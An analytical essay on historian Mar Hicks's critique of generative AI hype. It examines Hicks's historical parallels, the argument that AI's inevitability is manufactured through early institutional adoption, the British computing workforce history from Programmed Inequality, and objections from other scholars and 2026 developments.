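# Mar Hicks's historical critique of AI hype

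## Who Mar Hicks is and how they use history to judge technology

Mar Hicks is a historian of computing, labor and gender at the University of Virginia. Since 2023 they have argued, mostly in interviews and in one co-written essay, that the promotion of generative AI follows the same pattern as that of earlier technologies. Generative AI systems, such as ChatGPT, produce text, images, code or sound after training on large collections of human work. In Hicks's account, companies and investors present a technology as inevitable, institutions reorganize around it before it has proved its worth, and its owners and managers gain power over workers. Hicks calls this promotion hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and are made to win users, money or political support. The critique relies heavily on comparisons with the past, so its strength depends largely on how Hicks makes them.

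Hicks, who uses the pronoun "they", studied modern European history at Harvard and earned a doctorate in history at Duke. Before becoming a professor, they worked as a UNIX systems administrator, running shared computers for Harvard's Department of Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, according to their website. In The Good Robot's podcast interview *The Unexpected History of Computing with Mar Hicks*, they described the administrator of large technical systems as "the person trying to make sure that they don't fail". Much of Hicks's later work is about people in roughly that position, who keep a system going and get little credit for it.

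Hicks's first book, *Programmed Inequality* (2017), is a history of how Britain lost its early lead in computing by discarding the women who did the work. It won prizes from the Society for the History of Technology and the American Historical Association. Hicks then co-edited *Your Computer Is on Fire* (2021), an essay collection against techno-utopianism, the belief that more advanced technology will by itself make life better for everyone. They taught at the Illinois Institute of Technology in Chicago before moving in 2023 to the University of Virginia's School of Data Science, where they are an associate professor.

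Hicks was judging new technology by comparing it with old technology before ChatGPT came out. The University of Virginia's *Mar Hicks* lists popular articles by and about Hicks, including a 2021 Wired piece likening Facebook's fall from grace to Ford's and an April 2020 piece on what past disasters could teach people facing COVID-19.

### The statements on generative AI

Hicks has not written a book on generative AI. Their main statements are these:

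- 15 August 2023: a podcast interview. The Good Robot, whose hosts are Eleanor Drage and Kerry McInerney, released it with a full transcript. The hosts introduce Hicks as based at Illinois Tech, so they probably recorded it some months earlier. It contains Hicks's fullest account of what history is for.
- 11 October 2023: an interview with Hicks's new employer, UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A* (2023). It is short and friendly, and includes early remarks on language models and the replacement of workers.
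- Summer and 6 December 2024: an online conference, "Rethinking the Inevitability of AI", which Hicks organized with the historian Erik Linstrum. Hicks explained its purpose in another interview with the school, UVA School of Data Science's *Q&A*.
- 16 August 2024: an essay with David Gray Widder, who studies information technology at the University of Texas at Austin. The two posted *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate* (2024) as a preprint, and Harvard's Ash Center published a version later that year.
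- 21 August 2025: a magazine interview, Fast Company's *Historian Mar Hicks on why nothing about AI is inevitable* (2025). The introduction describes pronouncements about AI and work as marketing that ends by deskilling jobs, that is, by lowering the competence they require. That wording is the interviewer's.

Only the essay makes a written argument with footnotes. The other sources are interviews, in which Hicks can state a view without having to defend it, and two of the interviewers worked for Hicks's own university. Searches up to December 2026 found no statement by Hicks from that year, so all of Hicks's comments here are about AI as it was in 2025 or earlier.

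### Finding a parallel, then finding a repair

On the podcast, Drage asked how past crises might help people cope with present ones, and where looking back doesn't help. Hicks said the historian first looks for a past situation that closely resembles the present one. Such parallels matter, Hicks said, but have little value if nobody can draw a usable lesson from them. So the historian also looks for a case in which people who set out to fix a technological system had some success, and asks, "what were the exact mechanics of getting that done?" Hicks said it often took labor power, sometimes citizen protest, and frequently new regulation as well.

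The two steps may require different historical cases. Hicks acknowledged that a plain failure can teach something, but when the closest parallel offers no solution, they would turn to a less similar case in which people tried something that worked.

At the 2024 conference, for example, Zachary Loeb of Purdue University spoke about Y2K, the fear that computers which stored years as two digits would break down when 1999 ended. Loeb explained that little broke because large numbers of programmers had spent the second half of the 1990s preventing the breakdown. Many people have since concluded that the scare was overblown. Hicks repeated Loeb's explanation with approval to the UVA School of Data Science, and used it to answer people who now say that technical problems work themselves out in the end: "Well, they won't unless we've fixed them."

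Hicks's comparison of Y2K with generative AI is a good use of history, up to a point. It corrects a common misreading of Y2K and puts the programmers back into the story. But the two cases match only loosely. Y2K was a known fault with a fixed date, and the computers' owners wanted it gone as badly as anyone. In Hicks's account of AI, the owners profit from what critics want changed. The lesson that systems do not repair themselves still applies, but a different case is needed to show who will pay for the repairs or force them.

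Choosing cases because the repair succeeded also creates a problem. Successful campaigns may well have involved unions, protesters and regulators, but failed campaigns might have involved them too. Hicks did not address this on The Good Robot. Their insistence on exact mechanics helps somewhat, since tracing how a strike led to a concession is better evidence than noting that a strike took place. Comparing the victories with a few defeats would help more.

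McInerney worried that people take false comfort from comparing AI to nuclear weapons, reasoning that because the world put controls on the bomb, it can put controls on AI. Hicks drew a different lesson from the same history. They said the United States had very little sound military reason to bomb Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and made the people there into "a testing site" as well as enemies. Hicks concluded that governments and companies often release a technology to see what happens, whatever reasons they give in public. Historians still argue about why the United States dropped the bombs, and Hicks asserted this interpretation without defending it, so the comparison with AI is open to dispute too. But the point about AI can stand without the comparison. Hicks's more direct evidence was that companies were selling unfinished AI products as finished ones, and that other companies were buying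 them.

### "A feature, not a bug"

Hicks's chapter in *Your Computer Is on Fire* argues that sexism is a feature of certain computing systems, part of their purpose rather than an unintended fault. Hicks explained on the podcast that the managers in their historical case could see the harm that excluding women was doing, but left the arrangement alone because it was keeping certain people at certain levels, as intended.

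Hicks's present-day example is the gig economy, in which companies such as Uber and Lyft find customers for drivers through an app. Hicks said the damage to workers, to unions and to the livelihoods of New York's taxi drivers was "part and parcel" of the design, though some people treat it as an unfortunate side effect. If so, a patch won't fix it, because a patch restores a system to its purpose and here the harm serves that purpose. Hicks compared the remedy to stripping a house back to the studs and rebuilding it.

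Hicks reasoned the same way about facial recognition. Engineers can make these systems misidentify Black people less often, and they granted that this matters because it may mean fewer false arrests. But police can still use a perfectly accurate system to watch people and curtail their civil liberties. In such cases, Hicks said, the public may need to "put the brakes on" the system instead of correcting it.

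Calling a harm a feature can mean two things, which need different evidence. The first is that the designers wanted the harm. Showing this takes documents or testimony, and Hicks offered none about Uber or Lyft in the interview. The second is that the owners can see the harm and gain from it, so they have no reason to stop. An outsider can check this from prices, wages and contracts without knowing what anyone intended. This second claim is also enough to support most of what Hicks wants to conclude, namely that asking companies to behave better will not work. Hicks said, "We can't just rely on the fox to guard the hen house," and then called for laws backed by an enforcement agency. They added that class-action lawsuits can be very effective but are slow.

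Rebuilding from the studs may not be necessary, however. If a city set and enforced a minimum wage for app drivers, the app would still match them with passengers, but the company would lose some of what it gained from low pay. Hicks seems to accept this kind of remedy too, which is much more modest than rebuilding and much easier to imagine. Asked what they hoped for over the next ten years, they spoke of workers, consumers and local communities making harmful conduct "less profitable".

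### What counts as good technology

The hosts of the podcast The Good Robot ask every guest to define good technology. Hicks answered that a good technology serves the person using it, but more often the community around that person, and that its goodness depends on some collective understanding and agreement. By this definition, giving one person "a leg up over everybody else" is not enough to make a technology good.

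Hicks illustrates this with a surveillance camera on a porch. The owner gets the convenience of seeing when a package arrives, but everyone who walks past loses some privacy, including people who never agreed to it and may not know the camera is there.

Hicks thinks good technology is possible and that examples of it exist now. But it is often not the most profitable option, so an economy that selects for profit will tend to pass it over. Hicks's definition of good technology includes feminism as one of several philosophies concerned with community and equality, and Hicks said any of them could help.

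In October 2023 Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science that automatic text generators were inaccurate and biased, took people's copyrighted work, and used so much energy and water that even casual use might do significant environmental damage. By Hicks's account, generative AI resembles the porch camera, because the user gets a quick paragraph while other people bear much of the harm.

The definition is more useful for exposing hidden harms than for weighing them. Neighbors may disagree about the camera, with some welcoming it after a run of thefts. Hicks asks for collective agreement without saying how large the collective is or what happens when its members disagree. This is a serious gap for a product used worldwide, because the person who gains from a translation tool and the person who lives beside the data center may never belong to the same community. Hicks's preference for democratic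 approval before deployment suggests who should decide, but not how they should weigh convenience against water use.

### What the past can settle about AI

Hicks thinks such questions come up late because of how creators of technology treat history. Most, though not all, are "very committed to an ahistorical framework", Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science, because it is easier to do what they want if they ignore what came before. The public's ignorance also helps them, since people who do not know how earlier promises turned out are more likely to believe marketing that presents the next product as "almost like a secular savior", and to adopt tools that are not fit for the job. Hicks thought this especially true of AI, which has a fairly long history.

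The claim about motive is hard to test, and the claim that promoters of AI ignore history is not quite right, because they often talk about the past. According to Knowable Magazine, techno-optimists point out that the automobile put carriage makers and stable owners out of business but then created work in oil, motels and drive-in theaters, and ask why AI should be different. Widder and Hicks themselves complain that promoters cite past technologies, which now look natural and necessary, to make the latest one seem inevitable. A better criticism is that promoters cite successes such as the railroads and leave out failures.

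Critics can also choose which technologies to compare with AI, and this limits what either side can learn from a comparison. Widder and Hicks find the same early promotion, with its talk of an unstoppable future, around railroads, automobiles, electricity and computers, all of which remade the world. They also compare the AI boom with more recent ones in blockchain, the metaverse and virtual-reality goggles, which so far have not. If strong hype preceded both results, we can infer very little from the hype around generative AI about which result to expect.

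These cases show how sellers can entrench a product, whether good or poor, by persuading others to build around it early. They also refute the claims that the AI boom is unprecedented and that the winning technologies of the past were bound to win. A forecast, however, needs evidence about what AI itself can do, what it costs, and who will keep paying for it after the novelty has gone.

AI may also differ from earlier technologies in ways that undermine the comparison. Knowable Magazine cites economists at the International Monetary Fund who estimate that AI may affect as many as 40 percent of all jobs, including much skilled work. It also cites the economist Anton Korinek, who warns that human work could lose value and wages could fall even where jobs survive. If change on that scale comes, the story about motels will be little comfort. It would also weaken Hicks's parallels, at least those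 that lead people to expect AI to disappoint.

Hicks's best-known research shows the risk of forecasting from a pattern. They said on The Good Robot that more automation usually turns a field into feminized work, meaning work that employers give mostly to women and therefore treat as low-skilled and pay less for. British computing did the opposite, starting as women's work and becoming men's as managers realized how much power the machines gave them. Hicks calls it an outlier, and a forecast based on the usual pattern would have been wrong.

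## The argument that AI's inevitability is manufactured

In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks use the history of technology mainly to explain how promotion works. They criticize the claim that a technology is inevitable, meaning that it will spread whatever anyone chooses and people can only adapt. They argue that those who stand to profit from the technology promote this claim, and that enough people act on it to make it partly true.

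Claims that AI is inevitable are easy to find. In 2019 Sam Altman, the CEO of OpenAI, told The New York Times, "Technology happens because it is possible," a remark that Obsolete's *Human level AI is not inevitable* presents as a Silicon Valley mantra. Eisikovits (2024) writes in *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?* that AI advocates tell companies and workers they will fall behind without generative AI. Widder and Hicks point out that some forecasters also sell advice on using AI. The consulting firm McKinsey, for example, estimated gains of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion from generative AI, and it advises businesses on how to get them.

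### How a prediction becomes hard to undo

Laid out in order, the process that Widder and Hicks describe runs like this:

1. A technology's makers, investors and boosters (enthusiastic promoters who gain from its adoption) declare it inevitable.
2. Institutions that believe them build anticipatory infrastructure, meaning facilities, contracts, training and work routines for a technology that has yet to prove its worth.
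3. The sellers get the product into everyday work early, often too early, to "save a spot" for fuller use later.
4. The more people have rearranged their work around the product, the more it costs to take it out. This is path dependence: early choices make later alternatives expensive, even when the early choice was poor.
5. As a result, even a broken or second-rate product has a better chance of staying.

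Widder and Hicks think early integration improves a product's odds of becoming entrenched, not that sellers can entrench anything they like. In a footnote, they give an example of a poor product that spread anyway. It comes from Halcyon Lawrence, who wrote about speech recognition systems that for much of their history could not understand the accents of most of the world's English speakers.

While a technology is new, critics and users can still challenge the designers' assumptions and get the product changed. Later the design settles and people stop asking what is inside the "black box". Widder and Hicks support this idea with a 1996 article by Ronald Kline and Trevor Pinch on how rural Americans helped shape the automobile. Widder and Hicks think people can sometimes reject a technology outright before the design settles, though they call the window small.

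If they are right, removing a product may be expensive by the time there is evidence of whether it is any good. That is a good reason to argue about generative AI early, even for someone who expects it to turn out well.

### Schools and universities

Hicks saw the process begin in their own line of work. They told the UVA School of Data Science that in 2023 companies were in effect using the public as beta testers for unfinished software, without calling it a beta. School districts passed the message of AI's inevitability on to teachers, and university administrators passed it on to faculty and students.

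Promoters of AI in education claimed that it was inevitable. Widder and Hicks cite a June 2023 Fox Business report in which the founder of an AI company said so and warned that students who didn't use it would be at a disadvantage. An essay in The Hedgehog Review by a part-time writing instructor discusses a 4,000-word article on the coming AI university by Scott Latham, a professor of strategy. Latham's article used the word "will" more than 130 times and "could" only twice. Near the end, he warned that none of it could happen if professors and administrators ignored the change, which means that it isn't inevitable.

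Colleges then started to prepare, and Fast Company reported that a number of them were creating AI certificate programs, often with backing from AI companies, so that students could show employers they knew something about the technology. The writing instructor went to a workshop led by a former university president who was known for arguing for classrooms without digital devices. The former president began by telling everyone to open their laptops and prompt a chatbot.

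Administrators also wanted faculty and students to use generative AI, or at least be familiar with it, before anyone had held what Hicks calls the "critical conversations" about whether to adopt it.

There is less evidence about how difficult AI is to remove. A college will find it harder to close a certificate program with staff and students than to turn one down, and a teacher who has redesigned a course around a chatbot would have to redesign it again. But Hicks doesn't measure these difficulties. *Teach like a Luddite* (2025), by Charles Logan, T. Philip Nichols and Antero Garcia, describes a different problem, which is that tools that promise to save teachers' time often leave them managing the tools. That extra work could just as easily lead a school to drop them.

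Some schools have now done something close to that. Education Week reported in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (September 2026) that the two largest US districts had announced bans on student use of generative AI. New York City's ban covers elementary and middle schools, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These bans need not affect software for teachers and administrators, and they won't stop teenagers from using AI on their phones.

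Even so, the bans support Hicks's claim that institutions have a choice, and they count somewhat against the claim that early integration locks institutions in. Two enormous school systems changed course despite three years of pressure to adopt AI. Universities may be harder to change, but *Critical AI*, a page by the cognitive scientist Olivia Guest on olivia.science, collects work arguing that they too can and should resist.

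### The 2024 conference

The push in schools and universities and news of the technology companies' rising energy use prompted Hicks to organize the conference. UVA's Environmental Institute helped pay for it. Hicks told the UVA School of Data Science that the papers were more international than Hicks had expected, and that many people wrote to say they were glad somebody was raising the subject.

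Several speakers discussed what people now take for granted. Mél Hogan of Queen's University in Ontario argued in the keynote that turning everything and everybody into data is not neutral, and Hicks added that it does not help or hurt everyone equally. Ksenia Tatarchenko of Singapore Management University spoke about Soviet cybernetics, which reminded Hicks of how technology now leads government in the United States.

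Good outcomes can also look inevitable in hindsight. Y2K, the subject of Loeb's talk, can seem like a disaster that was never coming because programmers prevented it. Ali Fard of UVA showed something similar about cloud computing, which, as Hicks described it, keeps working because people keep solving its problems. If generative AI ends up serving schools well, it will be because people did a great deal of work, and promoters may then cite the result as proof that there was never anything to worry about.

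### What each parallel supports

Widder and Hicks point out that railroads, automobiles, electricity and computers needed tracks, roads, electrical grids and changes in workflow before they could become dominant. People had to decide to make these changes, and they could have decided differently. The education writer Leon Furze, in *The Myth of Inevitable AI*, puts the point more carefully, saying that television, electricity and the internet were never inevitable "in their current forms". It is hard to imagine a rich country today without electricity, but easy to imagine one with fewer cars and more trains.

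These four technologies were heavily promoted and still transformed economies. The railroads lasted, but they show that investors can lose money even on a technology that changes the world. *Artificial Intelligence Then and Now*, in Communications of the ACM, recounts that overexcited European investors funded far too many American lines, and that J.P. Morgan built a fortune in the 1880s by buying up the struggling companies cheaply.

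IBM is the closest match for anticipatory infrastructure. The company redesigned its customers' offices and routines to suit its computers, and Widder and Hicks think AI companies now ask for the same thing. They quote the saying that "nobody ever got fired for buying IBM", which suggests that institutions also go along because a manager who buys what everyone else is buying will get little blame if it goes wrong. But IBM was a recognized leader whose machines did automate office work, and Widder and Hicks call the analogy partial.

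IBM's Watson was AI that did not suit its buyers. After Watson won the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, IBM tried to build a health care business on it, and critics called the product a "mismatch" and even "dangerous". The company lost billions. Watson is an excellent example of overpromising, but it weakens the argument about entrenchment because hospitals did not become stuck with it.

Blockchain, the metaverse and virtual-reality headsets have the same problem. Widder and Hicks cite the end of Google Glass and weak American sales of Apple's Vision Pro. These cases show that the public can reject a product that very rich companies are pushing, but they don't show that early promotion can save a bad one.

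The main parallels are either useful technologies that lasted or disappointing ones that didn't. A bad technology that lasted because people had built around it would best support the argument, but Widder and Hicks offer only speech recognition for this purpose. Leaded gasoline, which they mention later for its harm to health, might have been a better example, since it took decades of regulation to undo.

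### Whether AI moves in cycles

Widder and Hicks end by saying that generative AI represents "the ebb and flow of waves past". Many people tell the history of AI this way, as a series of booms followed by "winters" in which interest and money disappear. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the usual explanation that researchers promised too much and funders lost faith, making large cuts in the United States after a critical report in 1966 and in Britain after another in 1973.

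The historian Thomas Haigh disputes part of this in a five-part series, listed in *History of AI* (Haigh, 2025). *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM, reports that membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's AI group grew from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 by mid-1978, supposedly the darkest years of the first winter. Membership measures interest, while Bender is writing about money. Haigh grants that the elite laboratories may have suffered, but the field as a whole was growing.

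Haigh accepts that a real winter began in the late 1980s and lasted about two decades. That leaves only one clear boom and bust before the present boom, too few to make a cycle. The revival also came from neural networks, which the field's mainstream had dismissed. Until recently, their supporters had mostly called the work machine learning.

The bust that Haigh describes in *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, is a better test of entrenchment than most of Widder and Hicks's own examples. The boom centered on expert systems, programs that applied rules taken from interviews with human specialists. Companies built plenty of anticipatory infrastructure by setting up AI groups, buying special software and hiring staff. The best-known system, at the computer maker DEC, began with 480 rules for configuring orders. DEC said that this system and a related one saved more than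 $40 million a year.

By 1989, however, DEC needed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that many. Companies that had bought the software to replace experts found they had to hire new experts to run it, and most gave it up. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, reached the market at about the same time, also through startups with close ties to universities. Both products found early adopters, but relational databases became standard in business because ordinary companies could keep them working at a reasonable cost.

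This doesn't refute Widder and Hicks, who say entrenchment depends on how far integration has gone. Integration has gone further this time. Haigh describes the older AI as mostly academic, funded by governments and rarely used outside the laboratory, whereas today's is commercial and runs across the big technology platforms. That makes another long winter less likely and path dependence a more serious worry than it was in 1989.

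### Adoption because it works

Searches up to December 2026 found no substantial reply to the argument that names Hicks, so the objections here are not direct replies to Hicks. The simplest is that people use AI because they like it. Ella Dawson, in an article in the Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *Who's Afraid of AI?* (2026), asks why so many people would use AI if it did nothing for them. In *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* (2026), a commentary on the site of the libertarian Cato Institute, Rikki Schlott concludes from history that technology makes lives better.

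In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), Lee Vinsel, a technology scholar critical of hype, explains more fully how this might work. He argues that hype gets people to experiment, but they keep only what they find useful because "people trust their experience more than they trust hype." Vinsel thinks generative AI has passed this test for historical research, Hicks's own field. That makes it hard to describe the generative AI of late 2026 as a broken product kept alive by promotion.

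Vinsel also says that when a boss forces a tool on workers, the boss is really the one adopting it. This exception helps Hicks a good deal. A person who dislikes a chatbot at home can stop using it, but a teacher whose district requires one can't, and the administrator who chose it may never have to use it. Widder and Hicks's mechanism works mostly through decisions like the administrator's. Dawson's question is a good one when applied to home users, but it is much weaker for everyone else.

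In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) studied chatbot companies' websites, statements by prominent technology figures and New York Times coverage from November 2022 to August 2024. Bareis treats the audience as a collaborator in making hype, because promoters need journalists and users to pass their promises along. The study supports Widder and Hicks's claim that the hype has already produced policies and path dependencies. But the word "manufactured" may suggest that companies had more control over the hype than any of them did.

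Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject inevitability but still expect AI to change nearly everything. *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025, rejects technological determinism, the idea that technology follows its own course and society has to keep up. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect enormous effects spread over decades. They argue that new methods, useful products and adoption each move at their own speed, and that institutions help decide what happens.

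Hicks could agree with nearly all of that, but is more worried. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can keep control of AI without drastic policy interventions, partly because adoption is slow. Widder and Hicks fear that institutions commit themselves too fast. ChatGPT had added 100 million users by February 2023, according to a figure Bareis cites. That fits their fear, but trying a free chatbot is a much smaller step than reorganizing a hospital around one.

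Maria Alejandra Pinero De Plaza, a health researcher in Australia, is more pessimistic about the chance to intervene early. Her article *AI is already here* (Springer Nature Research Communities, 2026) argues that societies rarely negotiate the terms of a technology before it is part of daily life, because convenience and commercial incentives drive adoption faster than public understanding develops. The outcome then depends on whether people have enough collective power to redirect the technology. This argument resembles Widder and Hicks's account of entrenchment, but it makes late regulation more important than early refusal.

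The historian Niall Ferguson would reject the parallels altogether because, in his view, no previous innovation, from fire to the internet, could have replaced humans entirely. If he is right, we can't learn much about AI from the railroads or the metaverse. But that wouldn't make AI inevitable, and people would have unusually good reason to debate a technology that could replace everyone before adopting it.

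### "Our rivals will"

A college president might accept everything Hicks says about hype and still adopt AI, for fear of losing students to a college that has. Companies and governments reason in the same way. In *The Best Resistance is a Demonstrated Alternative*, Brake, an engineering professor, separates strong inevitability, where nothing anyone does can change the outcome, from weak inevitability, where the outcome is very likely as long as the present forces stay in place. Competition makes AI adoption at most weakly inevitable. Widder and Hicks's mechanism also makes it weakly inevitable, since the forces they describe make adoption more likely.

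How much an institution should act on fear of its rivals depends on whether the product works. Refusing AI could ruin a company if it makes rivals faster and cheaper, but is an advantage if it only gives them more software to manage. The institution therefore still has to find out what the product does, although people often give fear of rivals as a reason for skipping that step.

The claim that AI is inevitable has misled people before. In the 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems, warned that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the public paid for a huge program of AI research. Japan did not overtake the United States, and Communications of the ACM recounts that the campaign was a great success but the research mostly disappointed.

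Sometimes, however, the rivals are real and have to stop together. In a Bluesky thread, Thierry (2026) lists cases where they did. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. In 1995 China and the other major powers agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, even though China was already marketing one. Genetically modified crops dominate American farms, but regulation and public opposition have kept them marginal in Europe.

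The crops are the best comparison, because they were a useful commercial product and a whole continent mostly rejected them. Blinding lasers were easy to give up because they had one narrow use. Nuclear weapons are a less encouraging example than Thierry suggests, since the powers racing to build them did build them. A professor of the history of science told The Bowdoin Orient (2026) that AI resembles the atomic bomb in that its makers saw the danger early but hurried anyway to beat their competitors.

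### Refusal and delay in 2026

The clearest refusals of AI in 2026 were directed at data centers. In an interview with Scientific American, the historian Jill Lepore took local resistance to data centers as a sign that what she calls the "Artificial State" is falling. In November, voters sided against data centers in nearly every ballot measure on the question, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). CNBC counted 41 local measures in 10 states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026).

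Data centers are the most literal kind of anticipatory infrastructure, so these votes interrupt the process that makes AI seem inevitable at an early step. They also show ordinary people refusing something they have been told they can't refuse. But the opponents talked mostly about utility bills, water and air pollution, and a town can reject a data center while its residents keep using chatbots that run somewhere else. A company that loses one vote can look for another site. Only many refusals, or a state or national rule, would make it build less.

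Some developers have begun to talk about slowing down as well. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

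On the same day as Amodei's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026). This is only a proposal, and it concerns future models, so it would not help a teacher who has to use the current one. But it is hard to reconcile with Altman's 2019 remark, because if companies can agree not to build something they are able to build, technology does not happen just because it is possible.

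## The argument that AI hype hides workers and strengthens managers

The administrator who orders a chatbot for a school is rarely the teacher who has to use it. Hicks's book *Programmed Inequality* describes a much bigger case, in which the British government reorganized computing to suit its managers and badly underrated the people who ran the machines. In *Girls Who Coded*, a review essay on three histories of women in computing, Miltner (2019) says the book's core argument is that computerization often helps one group consolidate power at another's expense. Hicks now makes much the same claim about AI.

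### How Britain lost its computer workers

The story starts at Bletchley Park, Britain's codebreaking center in the Second World War. Most of the thousands of people who worked there were women, and members of the Women's Royal Naval Service operated the Colossus computers. The women had sworn to keep their work secret. When news of Colossus began to come out in the 1970s, people assumed they had done low-level support work. Miltner reports that Hicks found a recent London museum exhibit that still described them as "tending" the machines.

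After the war, the Treasury created "machine grades" for the civil servants who ran the government's office machines and, later, its computers. These were low-paid jobs for women, with little chance of promotion. Until 1946, the civil service forced women to leave when they married. The government then repealed this marriage bar but built the expectation that women would leave when they married into the new grades, according to Megan Finn's review of *Programmed Inequality*.

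In a review for Times Higher Education, Gilbey (2017) reports that the 1953 pay scale for senior machine operators was £460 to £570 a year for men and £385 to £460 for women with the same skills and duties. Few men held these jobs, and their number was shrinking. Equal pay, introduced in the late 1950s, did not help women in the machine grades because there were no men in those grades whose pay they could match.

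This was feminized work in Hicks's sense. But they pointed out on The Good Robot that it still paid better than many other jobs open to women, so plenty of women wanted it.

In the 1960s, ministers and senior officials came to see computers as a way to direct offices, companies and even the whole economy. Controlling the machines began to look like a management job, and the civil service tried hard to stop women from supervising men. It therefore moved men with no technical training from its executive class into computing, and had women train their own bosses. In a passage that Finn quotes, Hicks writes that the reason for the change "had little to do with talent and everything to do with prestige".

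Boeva (2019), in a review for the journal Scientia Canadensis, notes that the men often left for private companies or work outside computing once they had learned the technical skills. The government kept ignoring the skilled staff it already had, despite a shortage.

Hicks finally connects the workforce to the machines. The government wanted a few educated men to control computing centrally, which favored large mainframes. According to BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, the government merged much of the industry into one company, ICL, in 1968 to compete with IBM. ICL concentrated on what the state needed and fell behind in the rest of the market. In Miltner's summary, a better labor policy would have let ICL offer a wider range of products. Hicks concludes that the state's actions "destroyed the British computer industry".

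### Other reasons for the decline

Hicks told Times Higher Education that they set out to learn how computing had gone from women's work to men's, and that the evidence led them, "to my surprise", to the industry's implosion. Government records, pay scales and interviews with the women themselves provide very good evidence of the change in the workforce, but the evidence that this change brought down the industry is weaker.

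Competition from IBM is the obvious rival explanation. In 1971, IBM had 62.1 percent of the world's installed mainframes and ICL had 2.6 percent, according to the Law Gazette. Archives of IT, which collects the history of British computing, says foreign competition was hurting the companies that became ICL even before they merged.

Hamilton (1997), in a thesis on British minicomputers, shows that the Ministry of Technology promoted them as well as mainframes, but American machines proved more competitive. Sumner (2010), in *History of Computing in the UK*, summarizes a book by the historian John Hendry, who found that government attempts to change the direction of computer companies were largely unworkable. If Hendry is right, the government might have failed to save ICL even if it had kept its best operators.

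American employers also kept women out of the better computing jobs, often by treating a college degree or mathematical training as a stand-in for skill, as Miltner reports from Janet Abbate's *Recoding Gender*. The American industry still outcompeted Britain's, so discrimination alone doesn't ruin a computer industry. Hicks reasonably answers that many institutions drove computing in the United States, while the state largely controlled it in Britain, so one bad staffing policy could do far more damage there. But then central control explains at least as much of the British industry's decline as the loss of the women does.

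British computer services also thrived in the 1970s and 1980s, according to Archives of IT. Services need a lot of skilled people, so the country as a whole can't have run out of them. The shortage may have been mostly within the government, which fits the men leaving for private companies.

The bluntest critic is the LEO Computers Society, which is devoted to an early British business computer. An unsigned entry on its site praises Hicks's research but calls the hypothesis in the book's title "at best dubious", without giving reasons. A more helpful essay from the Computer History Museum, by a curator who interviewed Hicks, treats the loss of women's labor as "a contributing factor" in the decline, if not the single cause. This is the most defensible version of the argument, and it is strong enough to support Hicks's point about AI, since it still holds that managers damaged a technical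 system because they misjudged who knew how to run it.

### Power or efficiency

In a 2023 interview with the UVA School of Data Science, Hicks said that "personpower" is a key element in all technological systems and that whole countries have suffered from overlooking it. At the time, some CEOs were fully embracing the idea that language models could replace workers. Hicks said this idea "isn't actually about efficiency; it's about maintaining a certain kind of power".

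The British case supports this only in part. In the early years the government put women in the machine grades because their wages were low, and the Computer History Museum notes that computerization would have cost far more if men had done the work. That was unfair, but it was a kind of efficiency. Later the government passed over trained women for untrained men who cost more, which power and prestige can explain but saving money can't.

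A company that replaces a copywriter with a chatbot looks more like the government in the early years. The chatbot is cheaper, which is enough to explain why a CEO would like it. Hicks's argument is stronger if the motives of cost and power go together, because a worker who is easy to replace is both cheaper and less likely to refuse an order. Other critics make the argument this way. The journalist Brian Merchant has interviewed hundreds of workers whose jobs AI disrupted, and *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) presents the change as part of a centuries-old struggle in which bosses use new technology as leverage. Garrison Lovely goes further in Jacobin's *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), arguing that the designers of the first computers already had labor discipline in mind.

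### The people behind the product

Hidden labor is human work that a system depends on but that its sellers or users don't see or mention. In AI, the term covers very different groups of workers, and Hicks discusses some much more than others.

Data workers label the examples that AI systems learn from and remove violent or abusive material. Sarah T. Roberts wrote about this kind of work in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, which Hicks co-edited, but Hicks doesn't discuss it in their 2023 and 2024 interviews or in the essay with Widder. The omission is surprising because data work may be the nearest thing in AI to the machine grades. Outsiders can also easily dismiss it as mindless, as officials dismissed the work of the women in those grades.

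Hicks discusses maintenance, which they used to do for a living. Their examples are the programmers who fixed Y2K and the people who keep cloud computing running. Finn notes that British officials in the 1950s and 1960s envisioned automated offices but left out the labor that the machines would need. A company that buys an AI system today still needs people who can tell when it has gone wrong, and it will miss that cost if it counts only the salaries it expects to save.

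Hicks says most about the writers and artists whose work AI companies use for training. They never worked for the AI companies, and many had finished the work years before anyone thought of training AI on it. In *Watching the Generative AI Hype Bubble Deflate*, Widder and Hicks cite the illustrator Molly Crabapple, who expects that some demand for expensive human art will survive but that editors will replace many working illustrators with fast, cheap generated pictures. Artists have fought back with technical tools and campaigns for regulation, but Widder and Hicks point out that this takes time away from making art.

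Their other example is SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, which went on strike in 2023. Widder and Hicks say it won "meager protections" against AI, and that the issue may have raised the strike's profile but also distracted from other important parts of the contract. It's hard to know whether the actors would have won more on pay if AI hadn't come up. Even meager protections have some value, and the actors got them because they had a union that could stop production, which freelance illustrators don't have.

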